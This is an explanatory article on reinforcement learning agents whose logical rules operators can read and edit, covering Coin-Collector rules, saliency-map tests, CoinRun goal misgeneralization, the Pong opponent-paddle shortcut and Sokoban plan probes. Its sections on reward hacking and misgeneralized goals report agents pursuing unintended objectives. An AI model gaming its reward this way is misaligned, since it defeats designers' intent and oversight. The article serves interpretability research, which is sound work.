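# Neuro-symbolic reinforcement learning agents whose rules a human operator can read and edit during training

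## Learned policies, logical rules and what an operator needs to check

A neuro-symbolic reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns how to act by trial and error and stores at least part of what it learns as explicit logical rules. Most reinforcement learning agents store everything they learn as numerical weights in a neural network, and a person cannot read the reasons for the agent's actions from those weights. With explicit rules, the operator, who supervises the agent and need not be a programmer, may be able to read the reason for an action and change the rule if the reason is bad. Researchers have built such agents mostly for small environments such as text adventures, grid mazes and Atari games.

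### How an agent learns a policy

Reinforcement learning runs as a loop. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, the state, and picks an action. The environment moves to a new state and sends back a number, the reward. A policy is the mapping from what the agent observes to the action it takes, or to a probability for each action. The agent is trained towards the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counted for less:

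return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99 and a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the shorter route has the higher return.

In many problems the agent sees only part of the state. Two corridors in a maze can look identical but require different turns, so the agent needs a record of where it has been.

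Q-learning, one of the two common ways to train a policy, estimates a number Q(s, a) for each state and action: the return to expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. After every step it corrects the estimate a little. In the form that Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives, the update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

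where s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the estimate for "go north" is 0.5, the step earns a reward of 1, and the best estimate in the next room is also 0.5. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.1, the bracket comes to 0.95 and the estimate rises to 0.595. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network produces the estimates and training shifts its weights in the same direction. The agent then mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, and now and then a random one, so that it keeps finding out about actions it has neglected.

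Policy-gradient methods, the other common family, learn the policy directly instead of deriving it from values. The network outputs a probability for each action, and training adjusts the weights to raise the expected return, making actions that led to high returns more probable. Many versions also learn a value estimate to make training more stable. Neither family requires the trained weights to make sense to a reader.

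### Predicates and rules

A predicate is a named property or relation that is true or false of things in a state. The predicate visited(north) is true if the agent has already been north. Some predicates relate two things, such as samecolor(k, d), which is true if key k and door d have the same colour. AND, OR and NOT combine predicates in the usual way, and OR is true when at least one side is true.

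A rule states that if certain predicates hold, the agent should take a certain action. *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) defines a symbolic policy as a set of such rules. It also assumes a function that turns each raw state into a list of true predicates, which determines which rules apply. First-order rules can contain variables. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from a grid game with locked doors: pick up X if X is a key, Y is a door, and X and Y have the same colour. This rule covers every key and every door. Without variables, somebody would have to write (or an agent would have to learn) a separate rule for each colour of key.

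### A room with three exits

The rest of this section uses an example from *Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with First-Order Logic*, by Kimura, Ono and colleagues (2021). Their work was motivated by the difficulty operators have with conventional policies, which are stored in black-box networks. This becomes a serious problem when someone has to solve a real-world task and verify what the agent learned. They argue that if people can understand and modify the trained rules, an operator can control those rules and design restrictions on what the agent does.

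Their test game, Coin-Collector, describes a room in text and accepts two-word commands such as "go east" or "take coin". Somewhere in a set of connected rooms lies a coin. Because the text covers only the current room, the program supplements it with facts from the agent's history. For each compass direction it records whether the text mentions an exit there, whether the agent has already visited that direction, and whether the agent originally came from there. ConceptNet, a public network of word meanings, supplies the information that "east" is a direction and "coin" is money, so the same rule can serve all four directions. The agent learned its rules from reward in a Logical Neural Network (LNN), whose nodes are weighted versions of AND, OR and NOT. In games of medium difficulty it arrived at this rule for moving, put here in slightly plainer notation:

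go(x) if [ found(x) AND NOT visited(x) AND NOT initial(x) ] OR [ found(x) AND all exits visited AND initial(x) ]

Under the first bracket, the agent explores by taking an exit that exists, that it has not tried, and that is not the way it came in. Under the second, it goes back out of a dead end. A formula like this, an OR of several ANDs, is in disjunctive normal form (DNF).

Suppose the agent is in a room with exits north, east and south. It came in from the south and has already looked into the room to the east and returned.

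| Direction | found | visited | initial | First bracket | Second bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | true | false | false | true | false |
| East | true | true | false | false | false |
| South | true | true | true | false | false |
| West | false | false | false | false | false |

The true facts are found(north), found(east), found(south), visited(east), visited(south) and initial(south). East fails the first bracket because the agent has already been there, and south fails it because of both visited(south) and initial(south). The second bracket fails for every direction because north is still unvisited. The agent therefore goes north, the only remaining option.

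Whether an operator can safely delete NOT initial(x) depends on how the program computes visited(x). Suppose the agent came from the south. If visited(x) covers everywhere the agent has been, NOT visited(x) already rules south out, and deleting NOT initial(x) does no harm. If visited(x) counts only the exits the agent has taken out of this particular room, visited(south) is false, and deleting NOT initial(x) would damage the agent because nothing else stops it from turning straight round. Kimura and colleagues describe the fact only as "which direction has already been visited", and the formula on the screen is the same in both cases, so an operator can't tell from either which meaning applies.

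### Four questions about one action

An operator who watches the agent go north and reads the rule has at least four separate questions to ask, and a good answer to one is no evidence about the others.

An operator needs to check which rule produced the action. Here it was the first bracket, with x set to north. A trace shows this by recording which conditions were true when the agent chose. *LOA* (Kimura, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2021) presents a web page that displays the trace for text games, with boxes for facts, circles for logical operations and rectangles for possible actions. Everything currently true is shown in red.

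A trace does not always fully explain why the agent chose an action. If two exits were unvisited, the rule would apply equally to both, and something outside the rule would have to break the tie. The agent also takes some actions at random during training. In the Coin-Collector experiments, the probability of a random action fell from 1 to 0.2 over the first thousand rounds and stayed there, so after that an operator watching the agent learn would see about one action in five chosen without any rule.

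Some designs permanently leave part of the choice to a neural network. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) use rules to choose among skills, such as "surface" or "rescue divers" in the Atari submarine game Seaquest, and neural networks to carry them out. In one version, only one rule can apply at a time, so an operator can trace each choice of skill to a single rule. In another, several rules can apply at once and a learned Q-function picks among the skills they allow. The researchers call that final choice only partially interpretable. In both versions, an operator can't trace individual joystick movements to a rule.

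An operator needs to check whether the facts the agent acts on are true. The predicate found(north) is the output of a text parser, which may be wrong. If the parser missed the northern exit, the agent would apply a sensible rule to a false description of the room. This is a matter of grounding, the link between a predicate and what it is supposed to describe. Reading the rules won't reveal such an error, so someone has to compare the predicates with the actual state of the environment. This is easy in a text game, where the software records where the exits are, but harder with images. Emunds and colleagues gave their agents ready-made object positions for the main experiments, and they concede that even the best object detector will sometimes make mistakes.

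An operator needs to check whether the displayed rule is what drove the agent. Kimura and colleagues obtained the rule above by picking out a network's high-weight connections, but the weaker connections it omits can still influence the network's output. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines fidelity as how faithful an explanation is to the model's true prediction. Assessing the rule's fidelity requires comparing what it recommends with what the agent does across many states. Agreement on "north" in a single room is weak support, since many other rules would also give north there.

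*Does the rule serve the intended task?* A rule can pass the three earlier checks and still fail this one. In an example from the web demonstration by Kimura and colleagues, the agent has just gone north into a room with doors to the east and south. A simple network whose rule is to use any door the agent finds recommends both, although the southern door leads straight back. The facts and the display are accurate, but the rule is not good enough. A fuller network that avoids rooms the agent has already visited recommends only "go east".

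Cases are harder when a rule earns plenty of reward but the designer has specified the reward badly. *Reinforcement Learning* calls it reward hacking when an agent maximises such a reward and does something the designer did not want. Even Coin-Collector has a small mismatch, because its training settings reward the agent for entering new rooms, while the object of the game is to find the coin. Entering new rooms usually helps the agent find the coin in a maze, but in a building where some rooms were off limits, the same reward would also encourage it to enter those.

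Evidence on this question has to include a measure of the goal separate from the reward. Emunds and colleagues count divers rescued in Seaquest as well as the game score, because an agent can score well mainly by shooting. Readable policies can also help a person notice that something is wrong. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) used agents that decide through named concepts to find a previously unknown misalignment in Pong, a game researchers had worked with for years. But somebody still had to know what playing Pong properly means, which can't be learned by inspecting the agent.

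### Readable by design, or explained afterwards

How much the fidelity question matters depends on where the rule came from. Some agents learn a readable policy directly, as a set of rules or a small decision tree. For others, researchers train an ordinary network first and then fit a simpler model to imitate it. The explainability literature calls the first approach intrinsic and the second post-hoc. Saulières's survey of work up to 2024 lists 54 publications under directly learned readable policies and 34 under readable copies of opaque ones.

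When the rules are a copy of the learned policy, the operator reads the copy while the policy chooses the actions, and editing the copy doesn't change the agent's behavior unless the copy then replaces the policy. Building the rules into the policy may reduce this problem but doesn't remove it. For example, the LNN is a network of logical operations with real-valued weights, and it yields a simple formula only after someone decides which weights are large enough to count.

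Explanations can also be local, covering a single decision, or global, covering the whole model. Operators will often want to edit a rule because of a local problem, such as one silly move in one room, but the edit is global and applies in every room the agent enters, including those where the old rule worked well.

### Before, during and after training

Rules can enter or change at three points, and the consequences differ enough that an experiment on one is poor evidence about another.

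*Before training*, a person writes rules that help the agent learn. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses partial rules to bias the agent towards promising actions while it explores, and allows for possible inaccuracies in the rules. Emunds and colleagues use a language model to draft the rules from the game's manual, and expect the user to check them and adjust thresholds and priorities.

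An edit *during training* is one after which the agent keeps learning from reward. This is the most demanding case because further learning can counteract the edit. Suppose an operator deletes one of the Coin-Collector agent's rules halfway through training. If the rule had led to reward, it could grow back, because reward prompts the network to add new AND nodes as well as adjust weights. The agent also learns from a memory of up to 500,000 past steps, many of which it would have taken under the old rule. If the edit keeps the agent out of certain rooms, it gathers no new experience there, so its estimates of those rooms' value stay the same. Kimura and colleagues give modifiable rules as a motive but did not test any of these effects. Their experiments measure reward and the number of steps to the coin.

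*After training*, the weights are fixed, so an edit stays in place. Most published edits are made at this stage. In *Neural DNF-MT* (2025), the researchers translate a trained network into a logic program, edit the program by hand, and convert it back into a network that includes the edit. The translation can reduce performance somewhat because it replaces graded weights with a few fixed values. Training the edited policy further would make this an edit during training, but the paper leaves that for future work.

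## Tests of neural policies: why their reasons are hard to find

A policy network turns an observation into an action by repeating one simple step. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by its weights, adds constants and applies a fixed function f, often one that turns negative numbers into zero:

h⁽ⁱ⁾ = f(h⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾W⁽ⁱ⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾)

The input h⁽⁰⁾ might be the pixels of a game screen, and the last layer gives a score for each action. Anyone with the file can print every weight and redo the arithmetic, but a single weight can't be interpreted on its own. Suppose a weight of 0.7 connects a pixel to a unit in the first layer. Whether a brighter pixel makes "up" more likely depends on all the weights leading out of that unit, and the 0.7 has no effect when the unit's total is below zero. The size of the weight is also partly arbitrary, because the agent's behavior doesn't change if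 someone doubles every weight and constant going into the unit and halves every weight coming out.

An operator who asks for the reason behind an agent's action wants a statement that refers to things in the game and predicts what the agent would do if those things were different. The prediction makes the reason testable, and most of the experiments below change the game and observe what happens.

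### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map laid over the screen, brighter where the input mattered more to the network's output. One way to make it is to blur a small patch and measure how much the output changes. Another is to cover a whole object with the background colour and compare the Q-values before and after. A third is to calculate how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel.

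Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents that researchers had based on saliency maps in 11 papers. Forty of these went beyond "the agent attends to this region" and proposed an explanation of its behavior, but only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then ran the missing kind of experiment, using versions of Atari games whose state they could set directly. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a gap in the wall, called a tunnel, lets the ball through to the top layers. A popular explanation held that agents learn to aim at tunnels, and the saliency map was bright there. If the explanation were right, the bright region should follow the tunnel when it moves. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient on the left and more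 salient on the right. Shifting the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern, so the brightness depended heavily on the tunnel's position on the screen.

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's figure. The researchers froze the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down. The agent's reward changed in every case, usually because it died early, so the displayed score did affect its play. Yet the map looked much the same throughout, and changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward (coefficients from 0.041 to 0.274). A third test examined whether enemies grew brighter as they came closer, as they seemed to. Over 1,000 frames there was no consistent relation between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies by hand had almost no effect.

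These tests show that a bright region in a saliency map is a poor basis for a causal claim until someone has tested the claim by changing that part of the game. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to come up with hypotheses. The tests cover two games and one type of agent, so they don't prove that saliency maps always mislead.

Another limit is that a map shows which inputs affect a decision but not how the policy uses them, as Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. Better maps would not remove this limit. For example, one Pong agent might always move towards the ball and another always away from it. Their maps could be identical, because the height of the ball and the height of the agent's own paddle affect both agents' decisions to the same degree.

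### Capable agents with the wrong goal

High reward in training doesn't show what goal an agent has learned. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents that stay competent in a changed environment but pursue something other than the reward they trained on. This can happen even when the reward is correct, unlike reward hacking.

Their best-known example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training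 favoured the intended goal.

Other environments gave similar results. An agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Another agent was trained in mazes where keys were scarce and earned reward only for opening chests. When keys were plentiful, it made detours to collect them all, including many it could never use.

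The formal definition of goal misgeneralization separates it from plain incompetence by comparing two explanations of the agent's path, one in which the agent was seeking some reward and one in which its policy wasn't optimising anything. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward in the new environment is low but the reward-seeking explanation is on average more probable. In a small grid world, this calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a misgeneralizing policy was goal-directed, against 0.07 for a policy that had memorised a route. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

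An agent's wrong goal can be hard to identify even after the agent has failed. The CoinRun agent might have been trying to move right or to reach the wall. Its training method used two learned parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values near the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate had peaked just before the wall. An operator who took the critic's values for the agent's goal would have predicted that the agent would stop there.

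More varied training helps. When only 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin far more often. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training that approximately maximises average return can still produce the wrong goal, because rare levels have little effect on the average. It also proves that this cannot happen when training approximately minimises the worst-case regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. In grid-world experiments, current regret-based methods were more robust than randomising the levels, though they didn't always find the policy the theory requires. These results all depend on having some training levels where the two goals require different actions, and a designer who has not thought of the wrong goal may not include any.

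### The Pong shortcut

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. Delfosse and colleagues trained agents that receive the positions of objects, compute relations such as distances, and choose an action with a small network. They then converted the network into a decision tree. When they read the tree's path for one game state, they found that the action depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and that the agent was largely ignoring the ball.

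They explained this seemingly absurd result by examining the opponent, which the game programs to follow the ball's height with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the two heights was 99.6%, though Kohler and colleagues give 99.9%. The opponent's paddle was therefore an excellent guide to the ball's height, and perhaps a more reliable one than the ball itself, which flickers on the screen.

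The researchers checked the finding with two altered versions of Pong. In one, the opponent was invisible but still playing. In the other, called LazyEnemy, it stopped moving after returning the ball. Both the tree-based agents and conventional neural agents had beaten the human reference score on ordinary Pong, but they fell to the level of random play when the opponent was hidden. The neural agents' saliency maps had not revealed the problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent playing properly.

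Hiding a paddle also produces a screen the agent has never seen, so a neural agent might fail only because the image is unfamiliar. LazyEnemy is a better test in this respect because every object stays visible, and Kohler and colleagues report that many policies fail there too. They also found that one of the six conditions in their own Pong program used the opponent's height, which they could correct by hand.

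Delfosse and colleagues call the problem previously unknown, but parts of it had surfaced before. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), which used a home-made Pong, had already raised the suspicion that agents trained against an opponent that constantly tracks the ball would use its paddle as a cue. *Learning Rules from Rewards* (2022) notes that the standard opponent follows the ball, though with a lower correlation of 0.84 in ten random games. Delfosse and colleagues were the first to show that agents trained on the standard game depend on the opponent. Anyone could have hidden the opponent from a neural agent years earlier without reading any rules, but the readable tree gave the researchers a reason to try.

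### How hard it is to compute an explanation

Perhaps a computer could do the searching instead. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) asked how the work of answering certain questions about a model grows with the model's size. They treat a model as a function that takes a list of true-or-false inputs and returns yes or no. The Coin-Collector rule from the previous section fits this form if its output is taken to be whether it recommends going north.

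A *minimum change* query finds the fewest inputs that must flip to reverse the answer. In the example room, flipping one is enough, because the rule would no longer recommend north if visited(north) became true. A *sufficient reason* is a set of input values that fixes the answer whatever the other inputs are. In this room, it is sufficient that found(north) is true and that visited(north) and initial(north) are false. A query can find the smallest such set or only check a proposed one. A *counting* query fixes some inputs and counts how many settings of the rest give a yes.

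| Query | Decision trees | Single-layer networks | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a sufficient reason | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Count the yes answers | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Computer scientists treat such problems as tractable. They widely believe that no polynomial-time method exists for the problems in the other classes, and that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Multilayer networks are therefore harder to explain than trees on all four queries.

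Kohler and colleagues cite this result as showing that such requests can be answered in polynomial time for trees but not for multilayer networks. This slightly overstates the advantage of trees, because finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete for them too. An operator can always read a sufficient set of conditions from the tree's path, but some of those conditions may be unnecessary.

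The theorems also concern only the worst case. If the usual beliefs about these complexity classes are right, no efficient method works for every network, but a particular trained network may still be easy to explain. With 20 true-or-false inputs, for example, there are only about a million cases, and a computer can try them all. The results also don't cover the size of the tree. A method that is efficient relative to the tree's size helps little if the tree needs a million branches to copy the network. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their queries concern single decisions. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the framework to whole models. Barceló and colleagues also don't claim that computational complexity measures what a person can understand.

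### Plans recovered from inside a network

By 2024, researchers had found signs of look-ahead in a chess-playing network and plans inside a network trained on Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push may make a level unsolvable. Two studies from 2025 examine Sokoban-playing networks in more detail. The networks in both studies learned from reward alone, without a built-in model of the game.

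In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) guessed that such a network might record, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next enter it and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. They tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict these directions from the network's internal activity at that square. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the routes improved when the agent had extra time before moving.

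A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short and a long route, then added the probes' patterns to the network's activity to make it take the long one. This worked for the agent's path in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on the layer, compared with roughly 30% for random patterns. It worked for the paths of boxes in 56% to 81% of trials, compared with 4% to 32%. This is much stronger evidence than a saliency map, because the researchers predicted a specific new behavior and then produced it.

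Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the weights themselves in a network of the same design. They found that many channels (grids of activity that match the board square by square) directly represent planned moves. A high value in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The weights between channels extend a plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative values that spread back along a blocked route and erase it. Where two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

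When the team wiped the memory of the 59 channels they had identified as carrying the plan, the agent's solve rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they wiped the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they wiped 37 randomly chosen plan channels. They also found a small mismatch between the reward and what the agent had learned. The agent loses 0.1 points for each step, yet the plan channels don't encode a route's length. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because a shorter plan joins up sooner. The team understood the network well enough to modify it. After they made the weights that extend plans 1.4 times as strong, an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level.

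Researchers can find a neural policy's reasons, and even change the policy deliberately, but this took a great deal of expert work. Bush and colleagues had to guess the right concepts before they could look for them. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand, could not interpret 21 of them, and describe their account as partial. A simple automatic labelling method helped them find the same mechanisms in four more networks, so some of the work can be reused. The network's design also helped, because its internal grids line up with the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a Sokoban network with a different design and in an agent playing a small version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

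Researchers have done similar work on language models, though these models learn mainly from text. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decoded maps and plans from a model's internal activity as it moved through grid worlds. The decoded plans were only roughly right. Their length matched the true route exactly in 16% of cases before the model reasoned about its move and in 19% afterwards, with a median error of one step.

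## Training experiments: learning readable rules from reward

Bush, Taufeeque and their colleagues needed a great deal of expert work to recover plans from trained networks. Other researchers try to avoid that work by making the agent learn rules from the start. But reinforcement learning improves a policy through small numerical changes, and a rule can't change gradually because it either includes a condition such as NOT visited(x) or doesn't. Researchers therefore let truth take any value between 0 and 1 and attach an adjustable weight to each piece of logic that the agent may keep or drop. After training, they read the heavily weighted pieces as the rule.

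A designer can attach the weights to the predicates inside a rule, as Zimmer, Feng and colleagues (2021) do in *Differentiable Logic Machines*, so that the agent builds its own conditions. If the designer attaches the weights to whole rules instead, the agent can only choose among candidates that a person or program has already written.

### How a weighted AND works

Kimura and colleagues put the weights on predicates in their text-game agent, the source of the Coin-Collector rule in the first section. They used the Logical Neural Network, which Riegel, Gray and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Logical Neural Networks*. Every node in such a network stands for one part of a formula. NOT x is simply 1 − x, and a weighted AND is

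AND(x₁, …, xₙ) = f( β − Σ wᵢ(1 − xᵢ) )

The xᵢ are the truth values of the conditions, the wᵢ are their nonnegative weights, and β is a constant that training can also adjust. In the simplest version, f turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. The node starts from β and subtracts a penalty, scaled by the condition's weight, for each condition that isn't fully true.

The rule go(x) if found(x) AND NOT visited(x) AND NOT initial(x) might have β at 1 and weights of 1, 1 and 0.2. If an exit meets all three conditions, the output is 1. If only the second condition fails, because the agent has already visited x, the output is 1 − 1 = 0. If only the last condition fails, the output is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Outputs of at least α, a threshold between 0.5 and 1, count as true, and outputs of at most 1 − α count as false. With α at 0.75, an output of 0.8 is still true, so the last condition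 can't switch the rule off on its own, and someone reading the network may leave it out.

Weak connections can add up, however. If a node had three conditions, each with a weight of 0.2, and all three failed, the output would be 0.4, which is neither true nor false. A displayed rule that left out all three would still recommend the action.

With graded inputs, an AND can also fail to count as true when both of its conditions do. Suppose α, the lowest truth value that counts as true, is 0.75, and a node has two conditions, each with a weight of 1 and a truth value of 0.75. With β at 1, the output is only 0.5. *Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks* (2021) gives constraints that prevent this. The output must be at least α when both inputs equal α, and at most 1 − α when one input is 1 − α and the other is 1. In this example, weights of 2 and a β of 1.75 just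 satisfy both constraints.

These constraints are awkward for an agent that has to discover its own rules. Every input must be able to make the AND false, so, as Riegel and colleagues point out, no weight can fall to 0, and the network can't learn to ignore an irrelevant fact. They propose either relaxing the constraints or using a specially shaped f, which keeps the node logical for plain true-or-false inputs even when some weights are 0. They tested logical reasoning, such as proving 25 problems from a theorem-proving library, and left methods for learning new rules to future work. Kimura and colleagues use the threshold α in their agent but don't specify which form of the AND it uses.

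### From a room description to a rule

At each step of Coin-Collector, a semantic parser turns the description of the room into facts such as found(north). ConceptNet, the network of word meanings, assigns each noun to a class, which determines which logical network handles it. One logical network handles directions and another handles money. The direction network takes the facts about each direction in turn and returns a value for going that way. The agent takes the action with the highest value. Because the network uses the same weights for all four directions, whatever the agent learns at a northern exit also applies to the other three.

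Each network has the facts in its first layer, several AND gates in its second, and a single OR gate that combines their outputs. After every action, the agent stores its observation, the action, the reward and the next observation. Every four steps, it draws a small batch from this memory, computes a loss from the rewards and adjusts the weights, much as deep Q-learning does with an ordinary network. Kimura and colleagues give no formula for the loss, so it is unclear how they match the OR gate's output to the return. The output can't exceed 1, but the return can, because the agent earns a reward for each new room.

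Picking out the strong connections after training gave the Coin-Collector rule for moving and a simpler one for money: take(x) if found(x).

### Fast learning, with help from the inputs

The researchers trained each agent on 50 small games in which the coin was five steps away. They tested it on 50 unseen games with the coin 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps away. Easy games have no dead ends, medium games have one per room along the best route, and hard games have two per room. The results are averages over five random seeds.

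One agent read the game's text with a conventional neural network. The others all received the same 26 logical inputs, made up of 13 facts and their negations. Five facts record whether the text mentions the coin and each of the four directions, four record which directions the agent has visited, and four record where it came from. The table gives the average reward on unseen hard games.

| Agent | Epoch 100 | Epoch 200 | Epoch 2000 |
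|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network reading the text | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Neural Logic Machine, an earlier neuro-symbolic design | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.66 |
| Ordinary network with logical inputs | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| AND nodes feeding an ordinary network | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| Logical Neural Network with shared rules | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The results in the last column depend mainly on the inputs. An ordinary network given the logical facts ended at 0.97, while the network that read the text ended at 0.04. The facts include a record of where the agent has been, which is the most important information for exploring a maze. The text-reading agent lacked the memory units that a related design adds to keep track of this. The people who chose the 13 facts had therefore already solved a large part of the problem.

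The logical agent's main advantage was that it learned faster. After 100 epochs it scored 0.95, while the ordinary network scored 0.19. Each epoch took slightly longer (3,000 epochs on medium games took about two hours, compared with an hour and a half), but the agent needed far fewer epochs. Its final routes on hard games were also somewhat shorter, at 42.0 steps against 46.3. On easy games, all the agents with logical inputs eventually needed 15.0 steps, which is the average distance to the coin if the five sizes were equally common.

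It is less clear which part of the design made learning fast. Adding AND nodes to an ordinary network barely helped, and that agent reached only 0.24 at epoch 100. Unlike that agent, the logical agent had no ordinary layers on top and used one rule for all four directions. Sharing the rule could account for much of the gain, because each experience then teaches the agent about four exits instead of one. The experiment didn't include the natural comparison, an ordinary network that used the same weights for every direction. Logic and sharing together work very well in this game, but the results don't show how much the logic contributes.

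The printed rule for leaving a dead end uses the condition "all are visited", which isn't one of the 13 input facts. A program could easily derive it from the four visited facts, but the paper doesn't explain whether the network learned this combination or a person supplied it.

Later work tried to reduce dependence on a parser made for a single game. NESTA, a 2023 system that IBM lists among its follow-up papers, combines a general-purpose semantic parser with a method for learning rules. According to the paper's abstract, NESTA generalised better to unseen text games than deep reinforcement learning and needed fewer training interactions.

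### The LOA demonstration

LOA, the web page that displays a logical network's trace, covers Coin-Collector and three other families of text games. The player can type any command or click an action the network recommends, and see which true facts led to each recommendation. The displayed networks include both trained rules and rules that people wrote in advance.

Kimura and colleagues state that they did not set up the demonstration to choose actions automatically, and IBM describes a player who selects each action by hand from a recommended list. IBM has released separate code that trains an agent. An operator supervising a learning agent would have a different task, because the agent would act without waiting and its rules would keep changing. The researchers report no way to edit a rule on the page and no user tests. They expect the display to help people understand the agent's reasons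 but provide no evidence that it does.

### Choosing from a list of candidate rules

An alternative is to generate many complete rules and use the reward to learn how much each one should count. Zhengyao Jiang and Shan Luo did this in *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning* (NLRL, 2019). Their program generates every rule of a certain form from templates, gives each a weight, and adjusts the weights with a policy-gradient method.

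NLRL needs a lot of memory because the list of ways to combine conditions grows quickly. There are 175 ways to combine up to three of 10 possible conditions, and 20,875 if there are 50. The number of conditions also grows with the number of objects and relations in the game. Jiang and Luo tested NLRL on simple environments made for the purpose. NLRL can also invent predicates to use inside rules, which make the policy harder to read because nobody has specified what they mean.

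*Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Dhami and colleagues, 2023) uses a trained neural network to narrow the list of candidate rules. Its system, NUDGE, starts from very general rules such as "jump if there is an agent and an enemy". It adds one condition at a time, scores the new rules, keeps the best few and extends those again. A rule's score is how closely its recommendations agree with the network's, divided by how often its conditions hold.

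Dividing by the number of states where a rule applies stops vague rules from scoring highest. Suppose an enemy is present in all 1,000 recorded states but close in only 200. The network jumps in 180 of those 200 states and in 20 of the others. If agreement counts as 1 or 0, "jump if there is an enemy" agrees with the network in 200 of 1,000 states and scores 0.2. "Jump if an enemy is close" agrees in 180 of 200 and scores 0.9.

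This search depends on the quality of the guiding network because it rewards rules for agreeing with the network, not for succeeding in the game. It may therefore leave a good rule off the list if the network never discovered it. If the network never took an action, all the rules for that action tie and the search becomes random.

### How NUDGE weighs its rules

Once it has its candidates, NUDGE fills a fixed number of slots. In GetOut, a game in which the agent must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy, there were ten candidates and five slots. Each slot has one weight per candidate, and a softmax function converts these weights into shares that add up to 1:

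share of rule i = exp(wᵢ) / Σ exp(wⱼ)

Weights of 2, 0 and 0, for example, become shares of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Every candidate keeps some share, so training can raise or lower it gradually.

To choose an action, NUDGE first computes how true each of a rule's conditions is and multiplies the values. The following example is adapted from *BlendRL*, by Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), whose rules work in much the same way. Suppose that in the Atari game Kangaroo, the condition that the player is on the same floor as a ladder has a truth value of 0.9, being on the ladder has 0.3, and being left of the ladder has 0.8. The rule "go up if on the ladder and on the same floor" gets 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and "go right if left of the ladder and on the same floor" gets 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

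NUDGE then averages the rules in each slot, weighted by their shares, and combines the slots with a smooth version of the maximum. Another softmax turns the values for the actions into probabilities. With only the two values above, the agent would go right with a probability of 0.61 and up with a probability of 0.39. An agent that draws its actions from these probabilities would try to climb almost four times in ten, which may surprise an operator who expects it to always follow the rule with 0.72.

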